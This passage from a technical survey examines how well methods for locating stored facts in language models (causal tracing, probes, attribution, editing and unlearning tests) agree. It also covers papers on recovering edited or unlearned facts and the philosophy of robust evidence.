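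*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the subject with a learned constant instead of adding noise. With this change, tracing located the relevant components more precisely and could sometimes detect an effect from restoring a single layer. This is another reason to try single layers first, as Zhang and Nanda suggest.

The distance between two methods' peak layers is easier to interpret than a rank correlation, but only if both peaks mean the same thing. Benz and colleagues projected GPT-2 XL's hidden states onto the vocabulary for the two Space Needle prompts whose traces peaked at layers 18 and 14. "Seattle" was already among the top ten tokens at layers 3 and 2, respectively. The order was reversed for Elon Musk's birthplace, where causal tracing peaked at layer 7 and the first token related to South Africa, "Cape", appeared at layer 39. These gaps of 15, 12 and 32 layers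 are between a peak and a first appearance, not between two peaks. Both Space Needle prompts also end in "downtown", which suggests city names by itself.

No single measure is enough to show whether two methods agree. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of explanation methods that disagreed strongly on every task and by every measure. A researcher who reports only one measure could therefore make the same two methods look consistent or inconsistent, depending on the measure.

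### Baselines for chance and for noise

If two methods each select $k$ of $n$ sites at random, they share a fraction $k/n$ of their selected sites on average. Two peaks placed at random in a 32-layer model are 10.7 layers apart on average. Methods said to agree should at least have more overlap or closer peaks than these chance levels, but this is not hard to achieve.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows that two methods can overlap far more than chance because both find neurons that matter for almost any prompt. The study applied the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts, in one layer of 3,072 neurons. It compared the top 20 neurons for each prompt with a set of 27 neurons that, according to the study, route information rather than store facts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to that set, about 40 times the 0.18 expected by chance. But the same neurons kept appearing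 whatever the fact was, with eight of them in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the answer's probability by 8 points on average. This conflicts with the 29% drop that Dai and colleagues measured in BERT, and the experiment is small, so it doesn't settle what those neurons do.

A better baseline uses mismatched facts. The researcher compares one method's map for the Space Needle with the other method's map for the Eiffel Tower, and does the same for many other pairs. If the average correlation is 0.85 for matching facts and 0.82 for mismatched ones, nearly all of the agreement reflects a general profile of the model. That result would still be compatible with a general claim, such as that early-to-middle MLPs recall facts. To test the general claim, the researcher needs prompts that don't involve recalling a fact, such as the grammatical sentences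 that Niu and colleagues used. If the two methods agree just as well on those prompts, their agreement isn't specific to facts.

Noise in each method limits how closely two methods can agree. Causal tracing, for example, gave peaks four to eight layers apart for Benz and colleagues' three wordings for the Eiffel Tower. If repeated runs of one method correlate at 0.64 and those of the other at 0.81, random error alone limits the correlation between the two methods to about $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.81} = 0.72$. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then be close to the maximum, but if both methods were perfectly repeatable, it would reflect a real difference between them.

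### Three output-scored methods on diffusion models

Park and Jo, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared causal tracing with two other methods on LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, and Dream, which has 7 billion. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo added eight blanks to each prompt and used the probability of the right answer at the first one. They then compared three methods at the last subject token:

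- Causal tracing restores the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers.
- Knockout sets the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers to zero in an uncorrupted run and records how far the answer's log-probability falls.
- Gradient attribution multiplies each coordinate of an MLP's output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability and adds up the products. Park and Jo averaged the absolute totals over facts and then combined the layers into the same ten-layer windows.

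These are the rank correlations they found, along with the correlation between tracing and the success of edits:

| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Editing success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The results for each localization method include only the facts that the model answered correctly in that method's own clean run, so the sets of facts differed slightly. Using only the facts common to all the sets changed the correlations by at most 0.01. Gradient attribution also covered the other tokens and was strongest at the last subject token.

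The early peak also appears with knockout and gradient attribution, which don't add noise to the subject, so the peak in these models is not just a side effect of the noise.

However, the correlations are less impressive than they look. Park and Jo calculated them from curves averaged over all facts, so they don't measure agreement on individual facts. The two also used windows of ten layers in models with roughly 30 layers, which leaves only two or three windows that don't overlap. The peak distance and the overlap of the top windows would have been more informative.

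The two checks are also closely related to each other, since gradient attribution is the quick estimate of a component's contribution described earlier. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues derive it by assuming that the answer's score changes linearly as the activation shrinks to zero. If $F(m)$ is the answer's log-probability when an MLP's output is $m$, then

$$F(0) - F(m) \approx -\nabla F(m) \cdot m$$

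Knockout measures the left side for one layer, and the right side, apart from its sign, is the gradient attribution. Agreement between the two mostly shows that the approximation works. All three methods also rely on the answer's probability, so they could all miss a component that has a backup.

Output scoring doesn't guarantee agreement, though, so the high correlations in LLaDA and Dream were not inevitable. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compared eight ways of ranking neurons in GPT2-large and Llama-7B. Ranking neurons by how much they increased the answer's probability selected ones in the deepest layers, 23 to 31, while two other methods also found important neurons from layer 17 upwards.

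The last row of the table compares localization scores with editing success. Park and Jo edited 500 facts at a time in four neighbouring layers, moved this window through the model, and averaged the localization scores over windows of the same size. In LLaDA, edits worked best where the tracing effect was strong. In Dream, edits kept working well in later layers, where all three localization methods gave lower scores. The weak correlation in Dream therefore reflects a mismatch between localization and editing, rather than a conflict between the localization methods. This fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. The editing and localization experiments used different facts, so only their average curves are comparable.

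Comparing layers at only one token also hides differences between tokens. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, causal tracing peaked at the first subject token. A comparison restricted to the last subject token would have missed this peak, even if the layers matched well there.

Rank correlation also ignores the height of a peak. Park and Jo compared LLaDA with LLaMA 3 on facts that the two models answered with similar confidence. Both models peaked in the early-to-middle layers, but LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57% as high as LLaMA 3's. Park and Jo conclude that recall in the diffusion models is spread across more layers and positions.

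### Probe-chosen layers against causal tracing

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran the closest published test of probes against causal tracing. To find out which components to train when removing facts from a model, they selected components with several localization methods, trained only those, and checked how thoroughly this removed the facts.

Guo and colleagues studied facts about which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Following Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding*, they trained a probe on each layer. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they took the MLPs in those layers to be where the models look up the sport. The probes determined only the range of layers, not the choice of MLPs. The researchers also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how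 the sport was represented, but left them out because earlier work had attributed the lookup to MLPs.

For comparison, they scored the weight matrices of every attention head and MLP with causal tracing and with attribution patching, a faster method that estimates patching effects from gradients. For each method, they added components from the highest score down until the selection had as many parameters as the probe-chosen MLPs.

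On the sports facts, attribution patching favoured later MLPs in all three models. Causal tracing did too in Gemma-7B, but in the other two models it picked out some of the early MLPs that the probes had identified, most clearly in Gemma-2-9B.

The late MLPs are surprising because causal tracing usually finds the MLP peak in the early-to-middle layers. A likely reason is that Guo and colleagues give each component a single score for all tokens. That score would include effects at the final token, where late components turn the recalled sport into an answer, as well as effects at the athlete's name. If so, much of the conflict comes from which tokens each method examines. Tracing the MLPs only at the last token of each name would test this. Using the same athletes and tracing single layers would make the result directly comparable with the probes.

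### What happened when they removed the facts

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the models to forget that the basketball players play basketball while keeping all other facts. The table shows how often the models still gave the original sport, first with the prompt used in training and then in a multiple-choice question with four sports. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
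|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs in the probe-chosen layers | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

After training the components chosen by attribution patching, the models never answered "basketball" to the original prompt but still chose it in 77% of the multiple-choice questions, so the sport was evidently still in the weights and the training had only blocked one way of retrieving it. Training the MLPs chosen by probes worked far better than training either set of components chosen by their effect on the output. Its advantage over training the whole model was much smaller. The models chose "basketball" in 11.0% of the multiple-choice questions after the probe-chosen MLPs were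 trained and in 19.6% after the whole model was trained, while guessing among four sports would give 25%.

Guo and colleagues then replaced the sports of 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes with other sports. Training the probe-chosen MLPs made the models give the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than training any other selection. When the researchers instead changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most selections performed about equally well. In further experiments, they switched off a precisely controlled number of individual weights instead of training them, and the probe-chosen layers still had an advantage.

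They also tested how easily the removed facts came back by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes and asking about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when the edit had targeted components chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when it had targeted the probe-chosen MLPs. However, edits that trained the whole model, all MLPs or random components gave results competitive with the probe-chosen ones. The test therefore shows that the components chosen by causal tracing were poor targets here, but not that the probe-chosen MLPs were especially good ones.

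Finally, Guo and colleagues tested whether the hidden states still held the original facts. They trained probes on the athletes whose sports they had left alone, then applied them to the edited athletes. Probes in early layers still recovered the original sport with a peak accuracy of almost 100% after edits to the components chosen by output-scored methods. Accuracy was lowest after edits to the probe-chosen MLPs, but in Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs lowered it about as much.

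The way this last test works favours the probe-chosen layers. Changing a late layer can't affect the hidden states of earlier layers, so if a method selects only late components, a probe on an early layer must still find the original sport. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

### The CounterFact experiments

CounterFact has too many different answers for this kind of probe, so Guo and colleagues chose the lookup MLPs with path patching. Path patching changes the signal from one component to another while leaving the sender's other connections intact. They first found the attention heads and MLPs that directly affect the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one, and called these the extraction mechanism. They then patched the paths from other MLPs into that mechanism and kept those whose patching changed the score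 difference by more than 0.02.

Edits to these MLPs carried over best to multiple-choice questions, and mostly to paraphrases too. Relearning never recovered more than 7% accuracy, so it couldn't distinguish the methods. Path patching still scores components by their effect on the output, though through a chosen intermediate step, so the CounterFact results don't test probes.

The same limitation applies to their table of overlaps, which covers edits to 16 CounterFact facts. It shows how much of each mechanism the output-scored selections contain:

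| Selection | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50.0% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Causal tracing | 30.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |

Guo and colleagues cite these figures as support for their view that output-scored methods mainly find the extraction mechanism. Comparing the figures with chance suggests a different reading for causal tracing. Each selection has about 1.13 billion parameters in models of 7 to 9 billion, so a random selection would contain roughly 13 to 16% of any mechanism. The attribution patching selection clearly favours extraction over lookup. The causal tracing selection contains about twice the expected share of both, with a slightly higher share of the lookup MLPs than of the extraction mechanism. The percentages are coarse because the selections consist of whole matrices. The 36.4%, for example, is 8 of 22 equally large matrices.

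Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use the overlaps to evaluate their own selection, which by definition consists entirely of lookup MLPs. For the sports facts, where they did use probes to choose the layers, they plot each MLP's scores but give no comparable table of overlaps.

### Which comparisons exist

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines causal tracing with weight transplantation, a more independent method, to choose MLP layers for removing people's identities from models that process images and text. It does not test the two methods against each other.

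The table lists the main methods covered so far. "Independence" refers to the three tests from the beginning: whether a method starts from traced sites, scores components by the answer's probability, or uses the same prompts and corruption as causal tracing.

| Method | What it measures | Site it reports | Independence from causal tracing | Direct comparison with causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
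| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | How far a restored state brings back the answer | Early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token; late attention at the final token | Not applicable | Other wordings move the peak (Benz and colleagues) |
| Gradient attribution and knockout (Park and Jo) | Effect of an MLP's output on the answer's log-probability | Early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token | Low: similar score and same prompts, but no noise | Made: correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between average curves |
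| Probes (Google DeepMind; Guo and colleagues) | Where a classifier can read the answer | Early layers at the end of the subject's name | High if they cover all layers and tokens | Partly made, through the components selected for sports facts |
| Path patching (Guo and colleagues) | Effect on the answer through the extraction mechanism | MLPs that feed that mechanism | Low: scores the output | Made: overlap of selected parameters |
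| Zeroing layers, scored by attributes rate (Geva and colleagues) | Loss of related words from the subject's state | Early MLPs at the last subject token | Fairly high: different score, but shared prompts | Partly made: broad regions in several models (Choe and colleagues) |
| Vocabulary projection | Tokens that a hidden state or a neuron's value promotes | Most readable in late layers | High for values, which need no prompts | A few prompts, using hidden states (Benz and colleagues) |
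| Singular value decomposition | Main directions of a weight matrix | Themes, not individual facts | High: uses only the weights | Missing |
| Knowledge neurons (Dai and colleagues) | Integrated gradients of the answer's probability | Top layers of BERT, at the blank | Low: same score, but no noise | Missing for the same model and tokens |
| Entity neurons (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*) | Consistent response to a name | Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B | High for the ranking | Missing |
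| Weight grafting (Nief and colleagues) | Whether fine-tuned weights at a token restore a new fact | Subject's name and final token; late MLPs in Gemma and Llama | Partial: changes weights, but scores the output | Missing for the same facts |

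## Whether editing and unlearning can decide between the maps

When two methods locate a fact in different places, one test is to edit the weights at each place and see which edit changes the answer. This test is weaker than it looks, because edits often work just as well at sites that no localization method had picked. Under this test, layer 5 looks like the storage site if an edit there makes the model answer "Paris" for the Space Needle and an edit to layer 15 does nothing. Hase and colleagues list many localization studies that checked their results this way, including the work on knowledge neurons.

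### How ROME changes a fact

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP. Let $k_*$ be the vector that this matrix receives at the last subject token. ROME first uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

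Here $C$ is the covariance (without subtracting the mean) of the vectors that the matrix receives on a large sample of text. It limits the edit's effect on other subjects. In the two-tower example from the section on weights, $C^{-1} k_1$ is $(1, -0.75)$, the vector that responds only to the Space Needle, so an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris does not change the Eiffel Tower's output. A real matrix handles far more subjects than it has dimensions, so the separation is approximate.

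Meng and colleagues used averaged causal traces to choose the layer to edit, which was layer 6 for GPT-J. The edits worked, and on average they were more effective at the last subject token than at other tokens. This looked like confirmation, since a method that assumes middle MLPs store facts as keys and values had succeeded at the location tracing had identified.

But the formula guarantees that $W' k_* = v_*$ whatever $W$ contained before. If $W$ were all zeros, and so stored nothing about either tower, the same edit would still produce $v_*$ for the Space Needle. Whether the edit changes the answer depends on $k_*$ identifying the subject and later layers using $v_*$, and neither condition requires the old fact to be stored in $W$.

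### Tracing effects and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested the connection one fact at a time. They took the 652 CounterFact facts that they had traced in GPT-J and used ROME to replace the right answer with a false one, at layer 6 and at eight other layers spread through the model. They measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

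A rewrite score of 1 means that the edit raised the false answer's probability as much as possible. If edits work best where a fact is stored, and tracing finds that place, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should get higher rewrite scores when edited there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers.

They then fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains ($R^2$). $R^2$ was 0.947 with the choice of layer alone, 0.016 with the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 with both. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer therefore explains about 0.1% more of the variance.

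Hase and colleagues also tested four editing problems other than injecting a false answer, each with four methods. These were ROME, MEMIT (which spreads a similar update over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table gives the range over the four methods and the largest gain for any method.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by the layer alone | Largest gain from adding tracing |
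|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer more probable | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer that it gives for the noised subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the right answer less probable | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the right answer more probable | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make the right answer more probable when the subject is noised | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

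Tracing did best on Fact Forcing, which is also the problem most like tracing because it uses the same noised input and target. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle MLP would work better than using the traces to choose where to edit. The result for erasure is more disappointing, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with erasing it.

The finding held across many checks, including a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, larger tracing windows, and localization by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, where adding tracing effects raised $R^2$ only from 0.927 to 0.929.

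### How much there was to explain

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Hase and colleagues had also tuned the editing methods to score highly, up to a limit of 99%. Scores therefore varied so little from fact to fact that there was little for any localization method to predict.

The high $R^2$ for the choice of layer probably comes almost entirely from layer 28, the last layer. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the other layers averaged about 0.98, layer 28 would have to average close to zero to produce that spread. An edit at layer 28 would fail wherever the model stored the fact, because ROME changes the MLP's output at the last subject token and no attention follows to carry the change to the final token.

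The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though. Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance for ROME. That left plenty of variation between facts for the tracing effect to explain, but adding it explained only 2.4% more. Some of the remaining variance must be noise from individual prompts, but a strong link between tracing and editing should still have been visible.

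Hase and colleagues still think that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact, but they treat the best place to intervene as a separate question. To explain why edits succeed at so many layers, they suggest that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute, and they conjecture that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers damages it badly. The ROME formula makes it somewhat less surprising, because the gradient descent that finds $v_*$ runs through all the later layers and so searches for an output that those layers can use.

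### Optimal edits at random sites

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that a better edit does not separate good sites from bad ones. This weakens the defense that the test only needs a less crude tool than ROME. They argue that a fair test needs the best possible edit at each site, because a weak edit might fail at one site for reasons unrelated to what the model encodes there.

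Wang and Veitch's example concerns truthfulness rather than stored facts. An earlier method called inference-time intervention trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. It picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed direction to their outputs. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the 16 chosen heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Intervening on the chosen heads made the model's answers much more truthful and informative than intervening on the random sets did ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

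Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed direction with an optimized edit. They trained a small update, acting only through the chosen heads, to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones. Editing the probe-chosen heads now worked about as well as training the output matrices of all heads at once, but editing random sets of heads was often just as good. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the full training on their own, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

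The original advantage seems to have come from how the edit was built. Inference-time intervention computes its direction from the same activations as the probes, so the direction is noisy at heads where the probe is poor. The same could happen with facts if a researcher uses the same data to find a site and build the edit. That would make success at the chosen site look more special than it is.

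The result may not carry over to facts. Truthfulness is a general tendency that many small changes might strengthen, whereas an edit about the Space Needle has to leave facts about other towers unchanged. The probe-chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers. Still, Hase and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts and MLP layers, and any study that edits only the site it favours is open to this objection.

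### Unlearning in the right weights and the wrong ones

Removing a fact might be a better test than replacing it, because a new answer can hide an old one that is still stored. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning works better when it targets the weights that store the information. They used questions and answers about invented authors, with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

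They began with three existing localization methods, each of which picked 10% of the MLP value vectors for unlearning. A random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting the target authors and retaining the rest. The methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues next made sure of the right ones:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the authors it should retain.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors and train only those on the authors it should forget.
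3. Unlearn those authors by changing only the planted vectors, or by changing only another random 10% that excludes them.

They tried four unlearning objectives on both models, with five random seeds, and scored each run by the area under a curve of retention against forgetting. Knowing the right vectors made no detectable difference, with every $p$-value above 0.3. With one objective on Llama, for instance, the average area was 0.619 for the planted vectors and 0.625 for the others. Five seeds can't rule out a benefit, but it would have to be very small.

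In a further experiment, they trained each set of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the authors to be forgotten. The unrelated vectors did this about as well as the planted ones, probably because both sets were scattered over the same layers. An unrelated vector in layer 12 can be trained to cancel what a planted vector in layer 12 adds. It could be harder to cancel a fact with vectors in a different layer. Most localization maps are about layers, so this limits what the study can settle about them.

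Cancellation also leaves the planted weights intact, and this may not be visible from the model's outputs alone, which Lee and colleagues used to judge forgetting. Boglioni and colleagues tried to expose any remaining information in their models with planted personal details. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other invented people. They then prompted it 200 times for each of 100 people it should have forgotten and counted how many had their details leaked at least once.

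After the attack, the method confined to the planted weights leaked the smallest share of email addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, both localizing methods, leaked a large share. SimNPO, which can change any weight, leaked more than the first method but less than the other two, although before the attack it had suppressed the addresses almost as well as the first.

The advantage was not general, since SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The method that was given the location of the planted weights also used a different unlearning objective from the others, which may account for part of its advantage. A cleaner comparison would apply the same objective to the planted weights and to a random set of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did, and then run the attack on both.

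### Maps that go out of date

A localization map describes the model before anyone edits it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that this undermines the whole practice of locating components and then updating only those. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on several tasks and kept recalculating the circuit, the set of connections between components that matters for the task. To measure how far it had moved, they added up the changes in every connection's causal effect:

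$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}} \right|$$

where $I_{ij}$ is how much the output changes when they intervene on the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. Circuits moved substantially when all the weights were free to change, even for tasks that the models had already mastered. If the important components would have moved during training, freezing everything outside the old map could hold the model back.

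The objection is weaker for stored facts than the paper's title suggests, because most of the movement was in attention. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe the MLP circuits, which they associate with knowledge, as "largely inert", and they think this is why locating knowledge before editing or unlearning it appears to work. The five tasks they tracked most closely included arithmetic and sentiment but not plain recall of facts, so the stability of factual MLPs is partly extrapolated. A researcher who edits a model several times should at least trace it again between edits.

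### Recovering an edit from the weights

Inspecting the weights has not yet located an individual fact in a pretrained model, but it can recover the new answer that an edit inserted. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this from the edited matrix without knowing the prompt, the subject or the original matrix. They make 600 known edits, put each edited matrix into the model, feed it five meaningless tokens, and train the other weights of that layer so that the model outputs the edited answer. On new edits made with ROME and a close variant, the method recovered the new answer 88 to 99% of the time in four models, and at least 85% of the time for relations not seen in training.

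They also reversed edits with singular value decomposition. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, large enough that it tends to dominate the decomposition. In GPT-2 XL, the top component of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update, and removing the top 11 components restored the model's original next token for 94% of edits. The best results were 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5, where the edit was less concentrated in the top components.

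When one matrix contains several edits, a singular piece can mix them, as one did with the two towers. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) therefore tries to undo a single edit by shrinking chosen entries within the strongest pieces.

This doesn't imply that ordinary facts are equally readable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, report that GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045, while after ROME it gave the edited answers 0.87. An edit is abnormally strong and lies entirely in a place the editor chose. A decoder like that of Youssef and colleagues also needs hundreds of matrices that differ by one known fact, which pretraining doesn't supply.

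Holmov and colleagues found that edits to different facts depend on some of the same weights. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that switches off part of an edited matrix, then tested it on 1,700 other edits. The mask removed 4.5 to 15.3% of the layer's weights, depending on the model and the method. For 68 to 82% of the unseen edits, the model then ranked the original answer above the edited one. Applying the mask before editing cut the success rate of edits from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact rather than overwrite it, by writing a signal so strong that later attention layers concentrate on it.

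The survival of the original answer is good evidence that a successful edit doesn't prove the old fact was in the edited weights and is now gone. But it doesn't show where the old fact is. ROME adds a term to $W$, so removing that term restores the original matrix and everything it stored. The original answer would return whether the fact was in that matrix or in another layer.

Recovering the original fact is more informative when the edit stays in place. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, learned a reusable addition to the prompt that steers an edited model towards its earlier answers. It recovered 80% of held-out edited facts across three models and five editing methods, without changing any weights. An edit can evidently pass the usual tests and still leave the original fact recoverable with an unusual prompt.

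### Which outcomes bear on storage

Successful editing or unlearning at a proposed site gives almost no evidence by itself for choosing between the maps. It shows only that the site can influence the answer, as can nearly every MLP layer at the last subject token.

A failed edit isn't much better evidence of where a fact is stored than a successful one, because edits can fail for many unrelated reasons. The change may be unable to reach the final token, as in GPT-J's last layer, or the edit may be poorly optimized. Even if a well-optimized edit fails, that shows only that new information is hard to insert at that site, and the old information could still come from those weights.

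Editing that succeeds at the site but fails elsewhere is stronger evidence than success at the site alone, provided that the other sites get equally good edits, contain as many parameters, and can affect the final token. Wang and Veitch's random heads show how easily an apparent contrast can disappear under these conditions. If the contrast remains, the site is special in some way, though perhaps only because the model identifies the subject there.

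Removing a fact in a way that resists relearning comes closest to testing where it is stored. If training only some of the weights makes a fact disappear, and it stays absent in other question formats and after retraining on different facts, the rest of the model is unlikely to still contain it in usable form. By this standard, the MLPs that Guo and colleagues chose with probes did better than the components chosen by causal tracing. However, training the whole model can also make a fact resist relearning, so the comparison has to include random sites of the same size.

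Suppose that causal tracing points to layers 4 to 6 and another method points to layers 14 to 16. A researcher could take three copies of the model and train a different range of layers in each to forget the cities of several hundred towers, using those two ranges and a third that neither method picked. The training objective would be the same for each copy, and training would continue until all three gave the right city equally rarely. The researcher would then retrain each copy on half of the towers and test it on the other half. If the model recovers 10% of the untrained cities after removal in layers 4 to 6 and 60% after removal in either other range, the result favours the early layers. If all three figures are about the same, the experiment can't decide between the maps.

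Another necessary control is to check that the edited model can still answer other questions about the Space Needle, such as when it opened. If it can't, the training may have damaged the weights that recognize the tower instead of removing the fact about its city, and that damage would also keep the city from coming back.

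## What agreement or disagreement between methods establishes

Relearning experiments take a lot of work, so most researchers will have only two or three localization maps and must decide how much to trust them. Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1950s. They had several imperfect tests for traits such as honesty but could not observe the traits directly, so they could only compare the tests with one another. The principles they worked out apply to maps of stored facts with little change.

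### How much a second method adds

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a finding robust if several independent ways of detecting or deriving it give the same result. He warns that robustness can be an illusion if the methods are not really independent, and that good researchers can overlook this for a long time.

A small calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the MLPs of layers 4 to 9 store a certain fact. Suppose also that each localization method points to those layers with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. If one method points there, the odds of the claim become $(0.3/0.7) \times (0.8/0.3) = 1.14$, which is a probability of 0.53. If a second, independent method also points there, the same factor applies again:

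$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} = 3.05$$

The probability rises to 0.75. But if the second method makes all the same errors as the first, it always gives the same result, so its agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.53.

Most pairs of methods fall between complete copying and complete independence. If the second method effectively copies the first half the time and is independent otherwise, their agreement gives a probability of 0.61. If they disagree, the probability falls to 0.25 no matter how often the second method copies, because the two can disagree only when it hasn't copied. Sharing parts of a procedure therefore weakens agreement as evidence much more than it weakens disagreement.

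Multiplying the factors is valid only if, once we fix whether the claim is true, learning one method's result does not change the probability of the other's. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this conditional probabilistic independence and distinguish it from the use of different materials, assumptions or theories. They show that results from methods that differ in these ways can sometimes support a hypothesis less together than one of them does alone, although many philosophers had thought such differences were enough.

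Localization methods can easily fall short in the same way. Suppose layers 4 to 9 might store the fact, or might only gather the subject's name at its last token, and that both methods react equally to either:

| What layers 4 to 9 do | Initial probability | Chance that each method points there | After one method | After two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the fact | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
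| Only gather the subject's name | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Averaged over the two cases in which the layers don't store the fact, the chance of a false alarm is still 0.3, so one method gives a probability of storage of 0.53, as before. But two methods now give 0.59 instead of 0.75, and adding more methods like these could never raise the probability above 0.60. A positive result from a test that comes out positive with probability 0.8 for storage and 0.2 otherwise would raise it from 0.59 to 0.85. Looking for a test that can distinguish storage from name gathering is therefore more useful than adding methods that can't.

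Biologists made this kind of mistake with the mesosome, an apparent new structure in bacteria that researchers observed in the 1950s and 1960s using both light and electron microscopes and several ways of preserving the cells. Stegenga and Menon report that most scientists now regard it as an artefact, partly because of new ways of preserving bacteria. Like preserving cells, adding noise to a subject's embeddings is a preparation step, and its side effects will influence every score computed from the same noised runs.

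Agreement between methods adds little extra evidence when the methods come from different research groups, because the groups can still share assumptions. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they benefit a group. Almost all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter. Their designers included both supporters and sceptics, but each model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which biased the models against group selection. When Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, he found that it was a strong force.

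Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can safely share an assumption that is well established. For example, tracing and probing both assume that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which is how a transformer works. The assumption that a component's importance shows up in the answer's probability is much less secure, so agreement between methods that share it is weaker evidence.

### Whether the maps are about the fact

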